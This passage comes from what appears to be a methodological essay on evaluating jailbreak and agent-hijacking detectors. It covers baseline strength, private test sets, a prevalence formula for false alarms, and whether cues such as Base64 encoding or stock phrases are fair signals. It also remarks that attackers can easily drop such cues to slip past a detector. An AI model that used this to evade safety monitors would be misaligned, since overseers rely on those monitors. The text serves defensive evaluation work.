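A developer can also make a method look good by choosing a weak baseline. In Ellington and colleagues' experiments on nine tasks, mean baseline strength was 0.88 after one attempt and 0.96 after five hours of repeated attempts. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the longer runs had access to more information, but it makes sense that a baseline improves with effort. The developer should spend about as much effort tuning the baseline as the method or, better, have someone with no stake in the result build the baseline. General-model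 baselines also go out of date. Mariaccia and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2025, and anyone who still cites those tests as proof that specialised safeguards lose to general models is ignoring the moderation results in BELLS-O.

Baselines are easiest to check when the test items are public. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing them, but Mariaccia and colleagues keep most of theirs private so that nobody can misuse the harmful prompts or train on the test. Waibl and colleagues compromise by giving access on request. A developer who can't share the items at all could let an outside evaluator run the baselines and publish only the scores.

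Real prevalence is often unknown, and it changes when attackers learn that an attack works. A developer can avoid guessing by stating the prevalence at which half the flags would be correct, which is 1/(1 + TPR/FPR). For the corrected detector in the invented announcement, with a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 3%, this is 1 in 25. A reader who believes hijackings are much rarer than that can expect most flags to be false alarms.

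The hardest judgement is whether a cue that a baseline uses is really a fault. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request in a jailbreak format as harmless, because they want detectors to judge intent. But a bank whose customers have no reason to write in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, might be willing to block all of it. For that bank, many of Lakera Guard's false positives would be correct flags, and a detector that recognised only the format would be adequate.

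Whether a detector can legitimately rely on a cue depends on whether the cue will still be there in use and how hard it would be for an attacker to remove. The month in which testers made their transcripts won't help a detector next year. An attacker can easily drop a stock phrase, but can't hijack an agent without getting it to do something its user didn't want. A developer who thinks a cue is legitimate should say so in the report and give the detector's score with and without it.
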